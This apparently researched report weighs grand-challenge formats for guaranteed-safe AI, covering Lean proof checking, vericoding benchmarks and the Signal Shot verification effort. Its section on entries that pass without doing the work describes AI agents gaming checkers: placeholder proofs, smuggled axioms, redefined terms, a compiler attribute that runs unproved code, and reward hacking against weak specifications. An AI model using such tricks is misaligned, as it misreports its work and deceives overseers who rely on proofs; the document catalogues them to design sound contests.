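# Candidate formats for a grand challenge in provable or guaranteed-safe AI

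## What a guaranteed-safe AI challenge would have to test

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety that aim to provide a guarantee, meaning a proof under stated assumptions that an AI system, or software written by one, stays within stated limits. Developers today mostly judge AI systems by testing them, which can expose failures but cannot show that none remain. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined this family of approaches.

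A grand challenge is one way to pay for progress toward such systems. A sponsor publishes a task, a scoring rule and a reward, and anyone may compete. At least five formats seem possible here:

- contests on large sets of programs that come with specifications
- a public effort to verify one widely used system
- contests in simulated physical systems for gatekeepers, which are verified components that let an AI system's proposed action through only if it provably meets the safety specification
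- bounties for counterexamples, meaning concrete inputs or attacks that make a system violate what its makers claimed for it
- contests between teams that build and teams that attack

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of a guarantee requires a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The specification is a formal statement of what the system must or must not do. The verifier is a tool that shows, by a proof or by a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification in every situation the world model allows.

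For a self-driving car, the specification could be a rulebook that requires the car to avoid collisions, stop at red lights and keep to the speed limit, and that ranks the rules for cases where they conflict. The world model would describe the car's brakes and sensors, the road, the weather and the other people on the road. It can give a range of possible behaviours for pedestrians instead of predicting exactly what each will do, and the verifier then has to show that the car follows the rulebook under all of them.

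Such a proof would cover every case in the model, including cases no tester would think to try. It would not cover a scooter that moves faster than any pedestrian in the model, or ice on a road that the model treats as dry. It also would not make up for a gap in the specification. A car that never moves causes no collisions, so the specification also has to state what the car should do. For the gaps in the world model, Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitors that check during the drive whether the assumptions still hold, and a backup system with a smaller set of rules for when they do not.

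They also give a simple way to account for doubt about the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each time step, and the proof covers n steps. The specification then holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the car's controller acts ten times a second and ε is one in ten thousand, this lower bound is about 94% for a minute of driving and under 3% for an hour. The car may do far better than the bound. The proof is equally valid in both cases, but doubt about the world model makes the hour-long guarantee nearly worthless.

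The 2024 paper grades each component on its own scale. World models run from level 0 (none) to level 5, where the specification holds in all possible worlds and no model is necessary. Level 1 covers black-box simulators, and level 3 covers causal models that experts have fully audited. Specifications run from 0 to 7. Level 3 covers hand-written rules for a few limited properties, and level 7 is a complete encoding of everything humans might want. Verifiers run from 0 to 10. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the tool can quantify how much of the space of cases it has left uncovered, and formal proof is level 9. The scales are independent, so a contest that scored only the proof would give full marks to a flawless level 9 proof that relied on a poor simulator and a specification with few rules.

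### What a proof takes for granted

A formal proof is a string of symbols in which every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Finding a proof can be very hard, because the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with their length, but checking one is easy. A proof checker is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows, and Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, point to one that takes about 300 lines of Python. Lean, the language behind most of the recent results, has such a checker at its core, which Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. Much of the method's appeal for AI safety is that nobody has to trust, or even understand, the AI system that wrote the proof.

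Every proof still depends on a trusted computing base, which is the hardware, software and assumptions that the proof takes for granted. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security firm got Lean to accept a very short "proof" of that theorem. For one extreme input, Lean's mathematical definition of a text-slicing function gave an empty string, while the compiled version gave back the whole text. Anything can be proved from that contradiction. The kernel was not at fault. The proof used a command that adds the compiler to the trusted computing base, and Lean's printout of the proof's assumptions listed that addition.

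The kernel has also had flaws, and in 2026 AI agents became very effective at finding them, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). Lean's developers responded with more checkers. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. That proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and a bug in the compiler could still spoil the result. The developers therefore also produced a version in a different programming language, where the same bug is unlikely to recur. Breitner, who led the work on con-leche, counts 36 checkers in Lean's public collection and has yet to see an AI agent try to exploit a kernel bug without being told to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026).

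This leaves little room for doubt in pure mathematics, but more in physical systems. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the underlying hardware. In the Rowhammer attack, for example, a program reads memory in a pattern that flips bits in neighbouring rows, an effect that a model of purely digital circuits leaves out.

Some critics think the word "guaranteed" is a mistake for this reason. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who declined to co-author Dalrymple and colleagues' 2024 paper, objected in the discussion under Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024), a list of research projects. Hatfield-Dodds argued that safety is a property of a whole system together with its social and technical surroundings, and that both the world model and the specification face problems that would be fatal in practice. As an exercise, Hatfield-Dodds suggested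 writing a specification for a biology lab that blocks unsafe outcomes without blocking valuable research. Dalrymple and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least writes them down. That seems a fair defence of the method, but a contest judge would still have to decide whether those beliefs are sound.

### What sets a grand challenge apart

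A grand challenge sets a public task that anyone may enter, and its sponsor fixes the scoring rule beforehand and pays for results. A grant pays selected researchers in advance for a plan, while a benchmark is a fixed set of scored problems that anyone may attempt but that offers no prize money. The usual models for a grand challenge come from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Its Cyber Grand Challenge ended in 2016 with a final in which machines found, exploited and patched software flaws without human help. In its AI Cyber Challenge, from 2023 to 2025, teams built AI systems that found and repaired flaws in open-source software.

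A bill summary from Senator Booker's office (2026) describes a programme under which the US National Science Foundation would run AI prize competitions, each worth at least $1 million, for "specific and measurable" goals. A smaller AI safety prize already exists. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026) offer at least $100,000 over several rounds for algorithms that take the weights of a random neural network and estimate its average output. Scoring is simple because the answer is a set of numbers.

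Most safety goals are harder to score than a formal proof. *AI safety prizes* expresses doubt that anyone can specify a solution to the alignment problem in enough detail for a technical prize, and suggests as one alternative a panel of researchers who would have to agree that the problem is solved. In a guaranteed-safety challenge, a proof checker can verify that a contestant proved a theorem, but somebody still has to judge whether it was the right theorem.

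### Where the idea came from

Tegmark and Omohundro closed their 2023 paper with thirteen challenge problems. The software problems include automating formal verification and building a large database of correct programs with their specifications and proofs. The hardware problems include building sensors whose readings are provably valid and devices that provably detect tampering. The last problem is to develop useful applications, among them AI that stops running after an expiry date, AI that runs only in permitted places, and a kill switch that works by cutting off a supply of cryptographic tokens. The paper offered these problems as research directions, with no deadline, scoring rule or money attached.

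Goldhaber and Omohundro came closer to a contest the following year. One of their fourteen projects is to demonstrate that an adversary with specified abilities cannot push a system into a specified unsafe state. Another is a mechanical lock that provably nobody can pick, which one commenter wanted to see as an open challenge at a hacker conference. The tenth project includes "a prize and incentive system" to generate the pieces of a guaranteed-safe system. They also ask whether one could write safety specifications for the prize itself so that contestants cannot exploit it, a question any sponsor would face.

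No sponsor appears to have announced a grand challenge under the guaranteed-safe name as of early December 2026. The nearest candidate is Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds a programme called Safeguarded AI. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme aims to produce an open-source toolkit that fleets of AI agents can use to make formally verified products, because AI writes software faster than it can be verified. But ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) cybersecurity call, issued in May, is a call for proposals, so it counts as grant funding rather than a challenge. ARIA's separate Scaling Trust programme is closer to a challenge, since ARIA has sought a partner to build and run an "Arena" of challenges and benchmarks. Specialists also hold small contests. VerifyThis, an on-site program verification competition, lists a prize for the most impressive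 use of AI in its *Latest Awards* (2026).

### What changed in 2026

When Tegmark and Omohundro wrote their paper, the best AI prover they could cite had proved 82.6% of the theorems in the Metamath collection, and fully automatic code verification was still a hope. Goldhaber and Omohundro reported in 2024 that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD in about two years, a forecast that now looks cautious.

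In 2026 AI systems produced machine-checked proofs of a size no human team had attempted. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Anthropic's Claude agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, with 13 million lines of Lean and 30,300 intermediate theorems. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, and Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that the company had put its results fully into Lean. The checking took 17 hours. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) roughly estimates that people would have needed 132,800 working hours to formalise the 166-page paper. That estimate compares human labour with machine time and relies on a guess that a research page takes twenty times the effort of a textbook page, but even if it is ten times too high,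 the reduction in effort is still very large.

The same change has happened in software. De Moura's *Lean* (2026), a March lecture by Lean's creator, describes how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and then proved the code correct for every possible input.

In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that runs to 17 million lines. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it within a day on four grounds. The formal statement was correct, and experts had already vetted it as part of Mathlib, Lean's main library. Dozens of people compiled the code successfully. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the code was exactly the vetted one. Several independent checkers accepted the proof. Computers can do nearly all of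 this work, but they can't decide whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.

Problems now tend to arise from that exception. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. Longer statements are harder to check. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. According to Xena, the best evidence that the statement is right is that an AI system proved it.

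This kind of evidence is much weaker for software. A slip in the statement of a deep theorem often makes it false, so no proof exists, whereas a slip in a safety specification is often an omission, which makes the proof easier. A contest that paid for proofs alone would therefore give contestants a reason to prefer weak specifications wherever they had a choice, and it would pay for something that is no longer scarce. Funders now pay separately for the careful human reading that could catch the problem. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports a $15 million effort by OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation to fund mathematicians who evaluate AI-produced research. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation but warn that a hasty version would probably do lasting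 damage.

Some proofs are still hard to produce, and the discussion of Goldhaber and Omohundro's list includes a dispute about large neural networks. A common way to bound a program's output is to track the interval in which each value must lie, but the intervals can become much too wide. For x − x, with x between 0 and 1, the simplest method returns the range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. One commenter argued that over the billions of operations in a language model, the bounds become too wide to guarantee anything useful. Omohundro replied that nobody needs to verify the network, because it can write a simple program for the task, with a proof, and the program can act in its place. The commenter thought that systems under such a rule would be hopelessly uncompetitive. The 2026 results support Omohundro's view that AI can write the proofs, but they do not settle whether simple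 programs can replace networks in open-ended work.

### Four questions for each format

Any format first needs a way to score specification adequacy, meaning how well a specification captures what people want from the system. A specification is sound if it does not reject correct behaviour, and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour. For example, a rulebook that forbids a car to cross the centre line even to avoid a child is unsound, and one with no rule about cyclists is incomplete. Researchers have ways to estimate soundness and completeness, but a sponsor has to build these methods into the scoring rule before the contest opens.

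Realism is separate from the quality of the specification, because an excellent specification for a simulated power grid can give an operator little information about a real one. A contest's realism depends on whether it uses real code or exercises, whether it relies on an audited world model or a convenient simulator, and whether attackers may target the hardware or only the parts the proof covers.

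Dual use is another concern, because results and tools that serve defence or research can also do harm. The AI agents that exposed flaws in Lean's kernel could also look for flaws in other software. A specification can itself be hazardous. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, but a public contest to build one might have to publish a precise description of what the machine must not make.

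The budget for a challenge has to cover writing the tasks, running the checkers, reading the specifications and settling disputes, as well as the prize. Large proofs can also require expensive hardware just to compile. According to the Xena post, when Anthropic asked the blogger to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the blogger's own computer ran out of memory, and the code compiled only after the company lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

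## Contests on large sets of specified programs

A contest on a large set of small programs is the simplest of the five formats to run. The organiser publishes a formal specification for each program, and an entrant's AI system submits code with a proof that it meets the specification. A proof checker accepts or rejects each entry, and the score is the share of tasks solved. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, call this kind of programming vericoding, as opposed to "vibe coding", where an AI system writes code from an informal description and nothing is proved about it.

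An organiser can also weight tasks by difficulty, or take time and computing cost into account. Difficulty is hard to estimate in advance. Bursuc and colleagues found that a specification's length is a poor guide to it. Long solutions fail more often than short ones, but nobody knows how long a solution has to be until someone has found one. Weighting each task by the share of existing models that fail it would probably be more practical.

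### One task from start to finish

One of Bursuc and colleagues' tasks is to add two whole numbers, each given as a list of binary digits with the lowest digit first, so 6 is the list 0, 1, 1. The specification assumes that both inputs contain only 0s and 1s. It requires that the output also contains only 0s and 1s, and that it represents the sum of the numbers the inputs represent.

The task file has holes for the code and the proof. An entrant could fill the code hole with the addition method children learn at school. The carry c starts at 0. At each position, the code adds the two digits and the carry, counting a missing digit as 0. It writes down the remainder s after division by 2 and carries the quotient c′ to the next position. When both lists have run out, it appends the last carry. For 6 and 3 this gives 1, 0, 0, 1, which is 1 + 8 = 9.

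The proof has to cover lists of every length. Each digit s is a remainder after division by 2, so it is 0 or 1. The two digits and the carry add up to at most 3, so the new carry is also 0 or 1. For the value, the entrant needs an invariant, meaning a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. Here it says that after k positions

(value of the k output digits) + 2ᵏc = (value of the first k digits of one input) + (value of the first k digits of the other).

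At k = 0 both sides are 0. If the next two digits are a and b, then a + b + c = s + 2c′, and multiplying this by 2ᵏ shows that both sides grow by 2ᵏ(a + b). Appending the last carry makes the left side the value of the whole output, which completes the proof. Testing every pair of 64-digit inputs instead would take 2¹²⁸ runs.

Lean marks an unfilled hole with `sorry` and prints a warning if one remains. Once the entrant fills both holes correctly, the file compiles without errors, and a further command lists the axioms the theorem depends on. If the code dropped the last carry, 6 + 3 would come out as 1. Lean would then stop at the proof's final step and display the equation it could not prove. An entrant would see the same kind of error if the program were right but the proof had a gap, so a rejection doesn't show that the code is wrong.

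The Lean version of this task also allows a shortcut, because the function that turns a list into a number is ordinary code that an entrant may call. A program could convert both lists to numbers, add them with Lean's built-in arithmetic and write the total back in binary. That would meet the specification but be of little use to a sponsor who wanted an arithmetic routine for cryptography. Bursuc and colleagues partly blocked such shortcuts in the other two languages with ghost functions, which exist only for the proof and cannot run.

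### The vericoding benchmark of 2025

The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in three languages. Lean requires an explicit proof. Dafny, a language designed for verification, and Verus, a verifier for Rust, use an automated solver to complete the proof with hints from the programmer.

Bursuc and colleagues took tasks from older sets of verified programs, sets of ordinary programming problems, and the documentation of NumPy, a mathematics library for Python. They also wrote 62 tasks on large-number arithmetic themselves. They deleted any code and proofs that came with the sources. Language models then translated specifications from one language to another, trying again when the result did not compile. Another model compared translations with their sources to catch requirements that had become trivially true, and the researchers read a random sample.

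These checks left 10,868 specifications, and the experiments used only those. The researchers also released the faulty ones for anyone who wants to study how to repair specifications. When they inspected successful solutions by hand, five for each language and source, they found that about 9% of the specifications were still too weak and another 15% were poor translations.

| Language | Specifications produced | Kept after checks | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
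|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 2,334 | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus/Rust | 2,334 | 2,166 | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 6,368 | 17.9% | 26.8% |

Each model had five attempts at a task, or ten for the large-number tasks, and received the checker's error messages between attempts. The usually quoted figures (82%, 44% and 27%) count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it, so no single system achieved them. The Lean percentages leave out about 4,000 tasks from a source with weaker specifications.

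The percentages are also weak evidence of which language suits AI best, because the tasks differ. Zhao, Yang and colleagues criticized earlier benchmarks in general for this problem in *AlgoVeri*, and built a set of 77 classical algorithms with identical requirements in all three languages. A contest that let entrants choose their language would need a similar set of matched tasks, or a separate ranking for each language.

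### What 2026 models score

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the whole benchmark with late-2026 models, but results on parts of it suggest that much of it is now easy. The forum post *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark* describes translating 26 of the Dafny tasks into SPARK, another verification language. A small model on one desktop computer solved 25 of them.

CLEVER, an older benchmark that supplied 161 of the Lean tasks, provides stronger evidence. In 2025 the nine models together solved 8.1% of those tasks. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested three coding agents on CLEVER, all able to run Lean and revise their work. The best agent proved its code correct for 92.3% of the tasks with sound specifications.

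VeriContest is a set of 1,007 competition problems in Rust, released in May 2026. At release, the best model, given the specification and the code, produced an acceptable proof on the first attempt for 13.95% of the problems. In October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) reported proofs for all of them in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*. They restated the problems in Lean as 1,325 theorems, which Claude Opus 5.5 proved in about 35 hours for $1,792. A second run tried a cheaper model first and cost about $643.

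The two results are not directly comparable, because Serbanuta and colleagues used a newer model and allowed up to 40 official checks per theorem. They therefore also ran the benchmark's own Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest known proofs, with ten attempts each. Opus 5.5 solved 49, but only 18 on the first attempt. Much of the improvement seems to come from letting the model read error messages and try again, which a sensible contest would allow.

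Proof tasks from larger projects have stayed difficult for longer. *VeriSoftBench* (2026) takes its tasks from real Lean projects, where proofs depend on many project-specific definitions. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, Lwin (2026) tested systems on 100 of VeriSoftBench's 500 tasks, and several solved all 100 under the benchmark's own rules. Lwin also describes a 28,600-line Lean development that GPT-6 Astra completed with some human guidance.

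The hardest set with published scores is probably Vero (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026). It has 43 whole code repositories, translated into Lean from other languages, with 2,705 specifications in total. An agent has to write both the code and the proofs, and a repository counts as completed only if the agent proves every specification in it. The best agent, based on GPT-5.5, completed 27 of the 43 within 90 minutes each, and ten were not completed by any agent. These results date from August, and GPT-5.5 has had several successors, so the best models can likely complete more than 27 now.

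Vero also shows how much the scoring rule matters. The same agent proved 87.3% of the individual specifications. Ye and colleagues count only complete repositories because easy specifications can inflate a partial score and an unproved specification may hide a bug. That seems the right choice for a contest about guarantees, though a sponsor might add smaller prizes for partial work to give weaker teams a reason to enter.

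### How an entry can pass without doing the work

The crudest way to cheat is to leave out the proof. Lean's `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and Dafny and Verus let a programmer assume something false, which makes anything provable. An entrant can also declare the statement they were asked to prove as a new axiom. The usual remedy in Lean is to list the axioms each theorem depends on and allow only the three standard ones.

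Ye and colleagues applied this rule to Vero and rejected 368 results. Most relied on compiled code, as Trail of Bits' false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem did. In one case, an agent ran such code to show that all 58 characters of an alphabet survive encoding and decoding. The claim was true, so the rule excluded honest work. It still seems worth keeping in a contest with a large prize, but entrants need to know about it beforehand.

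The rule works only if the organiser's own files comply with it. In Lwin's tests, the systems that solved all 100 tasks under the benchmark's rules solved only 88 to 96 under the strict axiom rule. Some of the projects' own lemmas contained unfinished proofs or relied on compiled code, so any proof that used them also broke the strict rule.

A subtler trick is to change what the theorem means. Lwin gives the example of redefining "greatest element of a set" as "element of the set", which leaves the theorem looking the same but makes it much easier to prove. In Lean, an entrant can also redefine "less than" across a whole project as a relation that is always true. Ye and colleagues defend against this by letting agents write only in marked regions, copying those regions into a fresh version of the project, and screening new declarations with fixed rules and a language model.

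The cleverest case they report involved a shortest-path library. For the proof, the submission defined its function as whatever number satisfies the specification, which made the proof immediate. It then used a Lean attribute that makes the compiler run different code instead. That code was a real shortest-path algorithm, and its output matched the reference on 20,440 generated graphs, but nobody had proved anything about it. Neither tests nor stronger specifications would have caught this. Vero's grader now rejects any submission that uses the attribute in its code.

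Entrants can also meet a weak specification trivially. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a model with the Dafny verifier's verdict as the reward. The reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, partly because the model learned to exploit weak specifications instead of implementing the intended programs. After Tan removed vulnerable tasks and let the model revise its answers, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

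The problem is much worse if entrants write their own specifications. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced a published method in which a model writes Dafny code from an informal description. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs on one benchmark, but 94.7% of those included no requirement on their output. The contests described here avoid this failure because the organiser supplies the theorem and entrants can't change it.

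Hidden tests are an easy second check on the organiser's specifications. Bursuc and colleagues hid their unit tests from the models, which could otherwise have written code just to pass them. Tests with time limits also catch programs that are correct but too slow. In five of the Vero runs that Ye and colleagues examined, an agent had replaced an efficient algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to verify. *AxDafny* (2026) describes a test harness that compiles verified programs and runs them under fixed time limits.

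### When the task itself is wrong

A faulty specification can also make a good entrant lose points. Sosso and colleagues found arguable errors in 80 of CLEVER's 161 reference specifications, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. All 161 tasks had passed the quality checks for the vericoding benchmark. Faulty tasks may therefore have caused some of the failures in 2025.

Vero has a partial remedy that a contest could copy. It lets an agent submit a machine-checked proof that no program can satisfy a specification, that several specifications contradict each other, or that the organiser's reference code violates its own specification. *WybeCoder* (2026) reports a similar rule for Verina, another Lean benchmark, where most of the models tested proved 12 specifications impossible to satisfy. A contest could award full marks for such a proof and drop the task for everyone else.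 This would not catch weak specifications, because they are easy to satisfy.

### Faults in the checker

Even with all these rules, a contest can pay for a false proof if the checker has a bug like those that AI agents found in Lean's kernel. A prize also gives people a reason to look for more such bugs.

Lean's official reference manual recommends the tool comparator for high-reward proof competitions. The organiser first writes the theorem statement in a trusted environment. Comparator then builds the entrant's proof in a sandbox, so that malicious code cannot interfere with the judging, and exports the finished proof as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it replays that data through Lean's kernel and checks that it proves the organiser's theorem. According to Reservoir's *Comparator* page, an organiser can add a second kernel, nanoda, written in Rust. Reservoir's *lean eval* page describes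 a benchmark that already works this way, with the official statement in a file that entrants do not edit.

Lighter tools miss some exploits. The documentation for SafeVerify, also on Reservoir, warns that it does not detect the kind of attribute used in the shortest-path trick, or code that tampers with files during compilation. A post in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) adds that it trusts any file a proof imports. Another complaint in the same discussion is that all these tools sometimes reject good proofs over tiny differences in how a statement is written. Contestants should therefore be able to run the official judge themselves before the deadline.

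An organiser can also require several independent checkers to accept a proof. Lean's Kernel Arena runs checkers written in Rust, Haskell, C# and assembly language on a shared set of tests. Checkers won't always agree. In Lwin's experiments, an independent checker accepted all 69 of the candidates it judged from one system, but only 62 of 70 from another. A rejection does not prove that a theorem is false, so the rules should specify in advance which checkers count and who investigates a disagreement. Delaying payment for a few weeks would also be sensible, so that the organiser can rerun every winning proof if someone finds a bug in that time.

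Dafny and Verus are weaker than Lean for independent checking. Serbanuta and colleagues, who sell a Lean-based tool, correctly note that anyone can recheck a Lean proof, whereas a Verus result is a solver's output that nobody can check outside Verus. This is a good reason to run a contest with large prizes in Lean.

### What short tasks leave out

Most tasks in the vericoding benchmark need fewer than 100 lines of code, and many concern a single function. They don't cover hardware, networks or people, so their world model is just the semantics of the programming language. Even that model is sometimes incomplete. Serbanuta and colleagues had to replace a floating-point square root with a whole-number version because their tool doesn't model floating-point arithmetic.

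The more serious omission is properties of a system over time. One of Vero's repositories is a piggy bank, a small program that holds money on a blockchain. Of its 23 specifications, 17 concern a single call, for example that only the owner can smash the bank. Agents proved all 17 in each of the eight combinations of agent and task mode. The other six concern every state the system can reach, for example that the balance in the program's records always equals the money it holds. No agent proved any of these six. Proving them requires an invariant that holds after every possible sequence of actions.

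Most safety guarantees claim that a system never enters a bad state, whatever happens. Entrants could therefore solve every task in a set of single functions without being tested on the ability that matters most for guaranteed-safe AI. Vero itself leaves out most concurrent systems, where several processes run at once, and has no tasks on keeping a proof valid as the code changes. A contest could include both, though the organisers would have to write many of those tasks from scratch.

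Somebody also has to supply the specifications. Serbanuta and colleagues do not yet know how well their results carry over to customers' code, where no benchmark supplies them.

### Whether hidden or renewed tasks help

Models may have seen the answers to public tasks in training. VeriContest's Verus proofs have been on GitHub since May 2026, before the release of Opus 5.5, so the score of 49 out of 50 may partly reflect memorization. A memorized proof is still valid, but it is poor evidence of what a system can do on new code.

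Hidden tasks would solve this for one round. The organiser could publish all the specifications at a fixed hour with a short deadline, or run the entrants' systems on its own machines. The tasks would no longer be secret afterwards, particularly if entrants sent them to models on a company's servers, so the contest would need a new set each year. That looks affordable, since Ye and colleagues spent about $60 on model use per repository, plus several hours to a few days of human work. At that rate, 50 new repositories would take around $3,000 in model use and perhaps two to seven months of one person's time.

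Keeping tasks secret prevents outsiders from finding errors in them. CLEVER had been public for about a year before the audit that found 80 faulty specifications. The best compromise may be to keep tasks hidden until the round opens, accept proofs during the round that a task is impossible, and publish everything afterwards.

New tasks would not prevent saturation, however. No Lean proofs of the VeriContest theorems existed when Serbanuta and colleagues began, yet Opus 5.5 proved all of them. The model may have taken hints from the published Verus proofs, but it still had to construct every Lean proof. It proved even the hardest group of theorems at only about three times the cost of the easiest. A yearly contest would have to get harder every year, most plausibly by using larger repositories and more properties that hold over time.

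Once most entrants solve everything, an organiser can still rank them by cost. In a ten-theorem comparison by Serbanuta and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 both proved every theorem at every setting, but Sol cost about $0.40 per proof and Fable between $3.59 and $7.97. Such a ranking would encourage cheaper verification, but it would be a weak reason for a large prize, because a sponsor could buy proofs for a thousand small programs for less than $2,000.

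## Public efforts to verify one widely used system

A sponsor could instead pick one program that many people already use and measure progress by the properties contributors prove about its code. This makes the task more realistic, because nobody wrote the code to be easy to verify.

The main example is Signal Shot, which began in Paris on 20 April 2026. It is a joint effort of Signal, which makes the encrypted messaging app, Max Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation, and the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean. In *Software Verification in Lean*, Bhargavan (2026) calls it a challenge to the community to verify the Signal protocol and app. In slides from June, Lean (2026) gives a smaller target, the protocol and its Rust implementation. Contest rules would have to specify which target applies, since an app contains far more code than its encryption protocol. Signal Shot doesn't appear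 to offer prize money, so for now it is a collaboration rather than a contest.

### What Signal Shot sets out to prove

The Signal protocol encrypts messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them. Other large messaging products also use it, and Signal says it protects messages that billions of people exchange every day. Two devices first agree on a secret key through a handshake called PQXDH. A mechanism called a ratchet then keeps replacing the keys as the conversation continues. The protocol aims to provide forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means that the conversation becomes private again some time after a theft.

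Researchers have proved properties like these for years, but mostly about models of the protocol. Symbolic Software's *Verifpal Verifies Signal Across Three Messages* (2026) announces one such proof and notes that its author had analysed a similar model in 2016. A model describes which messages the two sides send and what an attacker can do with them. It leaves out the code that implements the protocol, so the proof would still hold if a programmer had forgotten to check a signature.

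Signal Shot's plan is meant to close this gap. Tegmark (2026) describes its stages in *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*. In the first, some contributors write formal models of the protocols and the attacker and prove security properties about them, while others prove that individual Rust functions do what they should. In the next, contributors show that the functions carry out the protocol. The last stage covers managing whole sessions and how the separate protocols combine.

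### From Rust code to a Lean theorem

A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean, where each Rust function becomes a mathematical function. A contributor then states and proves a theorem about that function.

Tegmark's example comes from curve25519-dalek, a library that Signal uses for arithmetic on very large numbers. The library works modulo the prime p = 2²⁵⁵ − 19 and stores each number as five 64-bit parts:

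x = a₀ + 2⁵¹a₁ + 2¹⁰²a₂ + 2¹⁵³a₃ + 2²⁰⁴a₄

The parts grow during a calculation, so a routine has to shrink them. It keeps the lowest 51 bits of each part and carries the rest to the next part. The carry c from the last part represents c·2²⁵⁵. Since 2²⁵⁵ = p + 19, the routine can add 19c to the first part instead, which changes x only by a multiple of p.

The specification requires that, for any input, the output equals the input modulo p and that both the output and each of its parts stay within size limits. The limit on the parts holds because a 64-bit part leaves a carry of at most 13 bits, so every new part is below 2⁵¹ + 19·2¹³, which is less than 2⁵². Programmers write such routines for speed, and it is hard to see from the code alone that they are correct.

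Aeneas cannot yet translate everything in the library, so contributors sometimes change the Rust source first. The Beneficial AI Foundation records these changes in a public file. Until the library's maintainers make the same changes, the proof applies to a slightly different program from the one people run. Aeneas is also part of the trusted computing base, since a mistake in it could lead to a true theorem about the wrong function.

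The method works on production code. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports proofs about Rust code that Microsoft has deployed in SymCrypt, its core cryptographic library, including the hash function SHA-3 and the post-quantum encryption standard ML-KEM. The work also exposed minor flaws.

### Who does what, and who gets credit

Under Tegmark's plan, humans write the specifications and AI agents can write the proofs. Lean checks that the proofs are correct, and humans then read them to see whether they are clear and easy to maintain.

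The foundation's public tracker for curve25519-dalek shows how far each function has progressed, from a draft specification in ordinary language to a formal one in Lean and then a proof. It links each function to the open issues and proposed changes on GitHub that mention it by name, so a newcomer can see what is free to work on. Tegmark also describes tools that map the calls between functions and list every unfinished proof and added axiom, with a reason for each.

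Contributors seem to be credited only through GitHub's records. Some commits in a related project list several people and Claude Opus 4.5 as joint authors. These records are good enough for volunteers, but a sponsor could not use them to decide how to split a prize.

Beneficial AI Foundation's *Formally Verifying* describes a parallel effort to verify the same library in Verus. Two independent proofs may catch more mistakes than one, but a sponsor who pays per property would have to decide whether to pay for the second.

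### What had been proved by late 2026

Signal Shot does not seem to have published a total count of finished properties. The largest result about Signal's code came from Google DeepMind in November. This was apparently a separate project, although one of its authors, Sam Schlesinger of Google, is also listed as a Signal Shot collaborator.

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proves security properties of libsignal, Signal's reference implementation, at the level of the machine instructions that the processor runs. The proofs therefore don't depend on the Rust compiler or a translator like Aeneas being correct, but they do depend on a correct formal description of the processor's instructions. A human-guided agent wrote the specifications, a team of other agents wrote the proofs, and Lean's kernel checked each proof against the approved specification. The proofs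 total about 6.5 million lines and rely on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and instruction descriptions.

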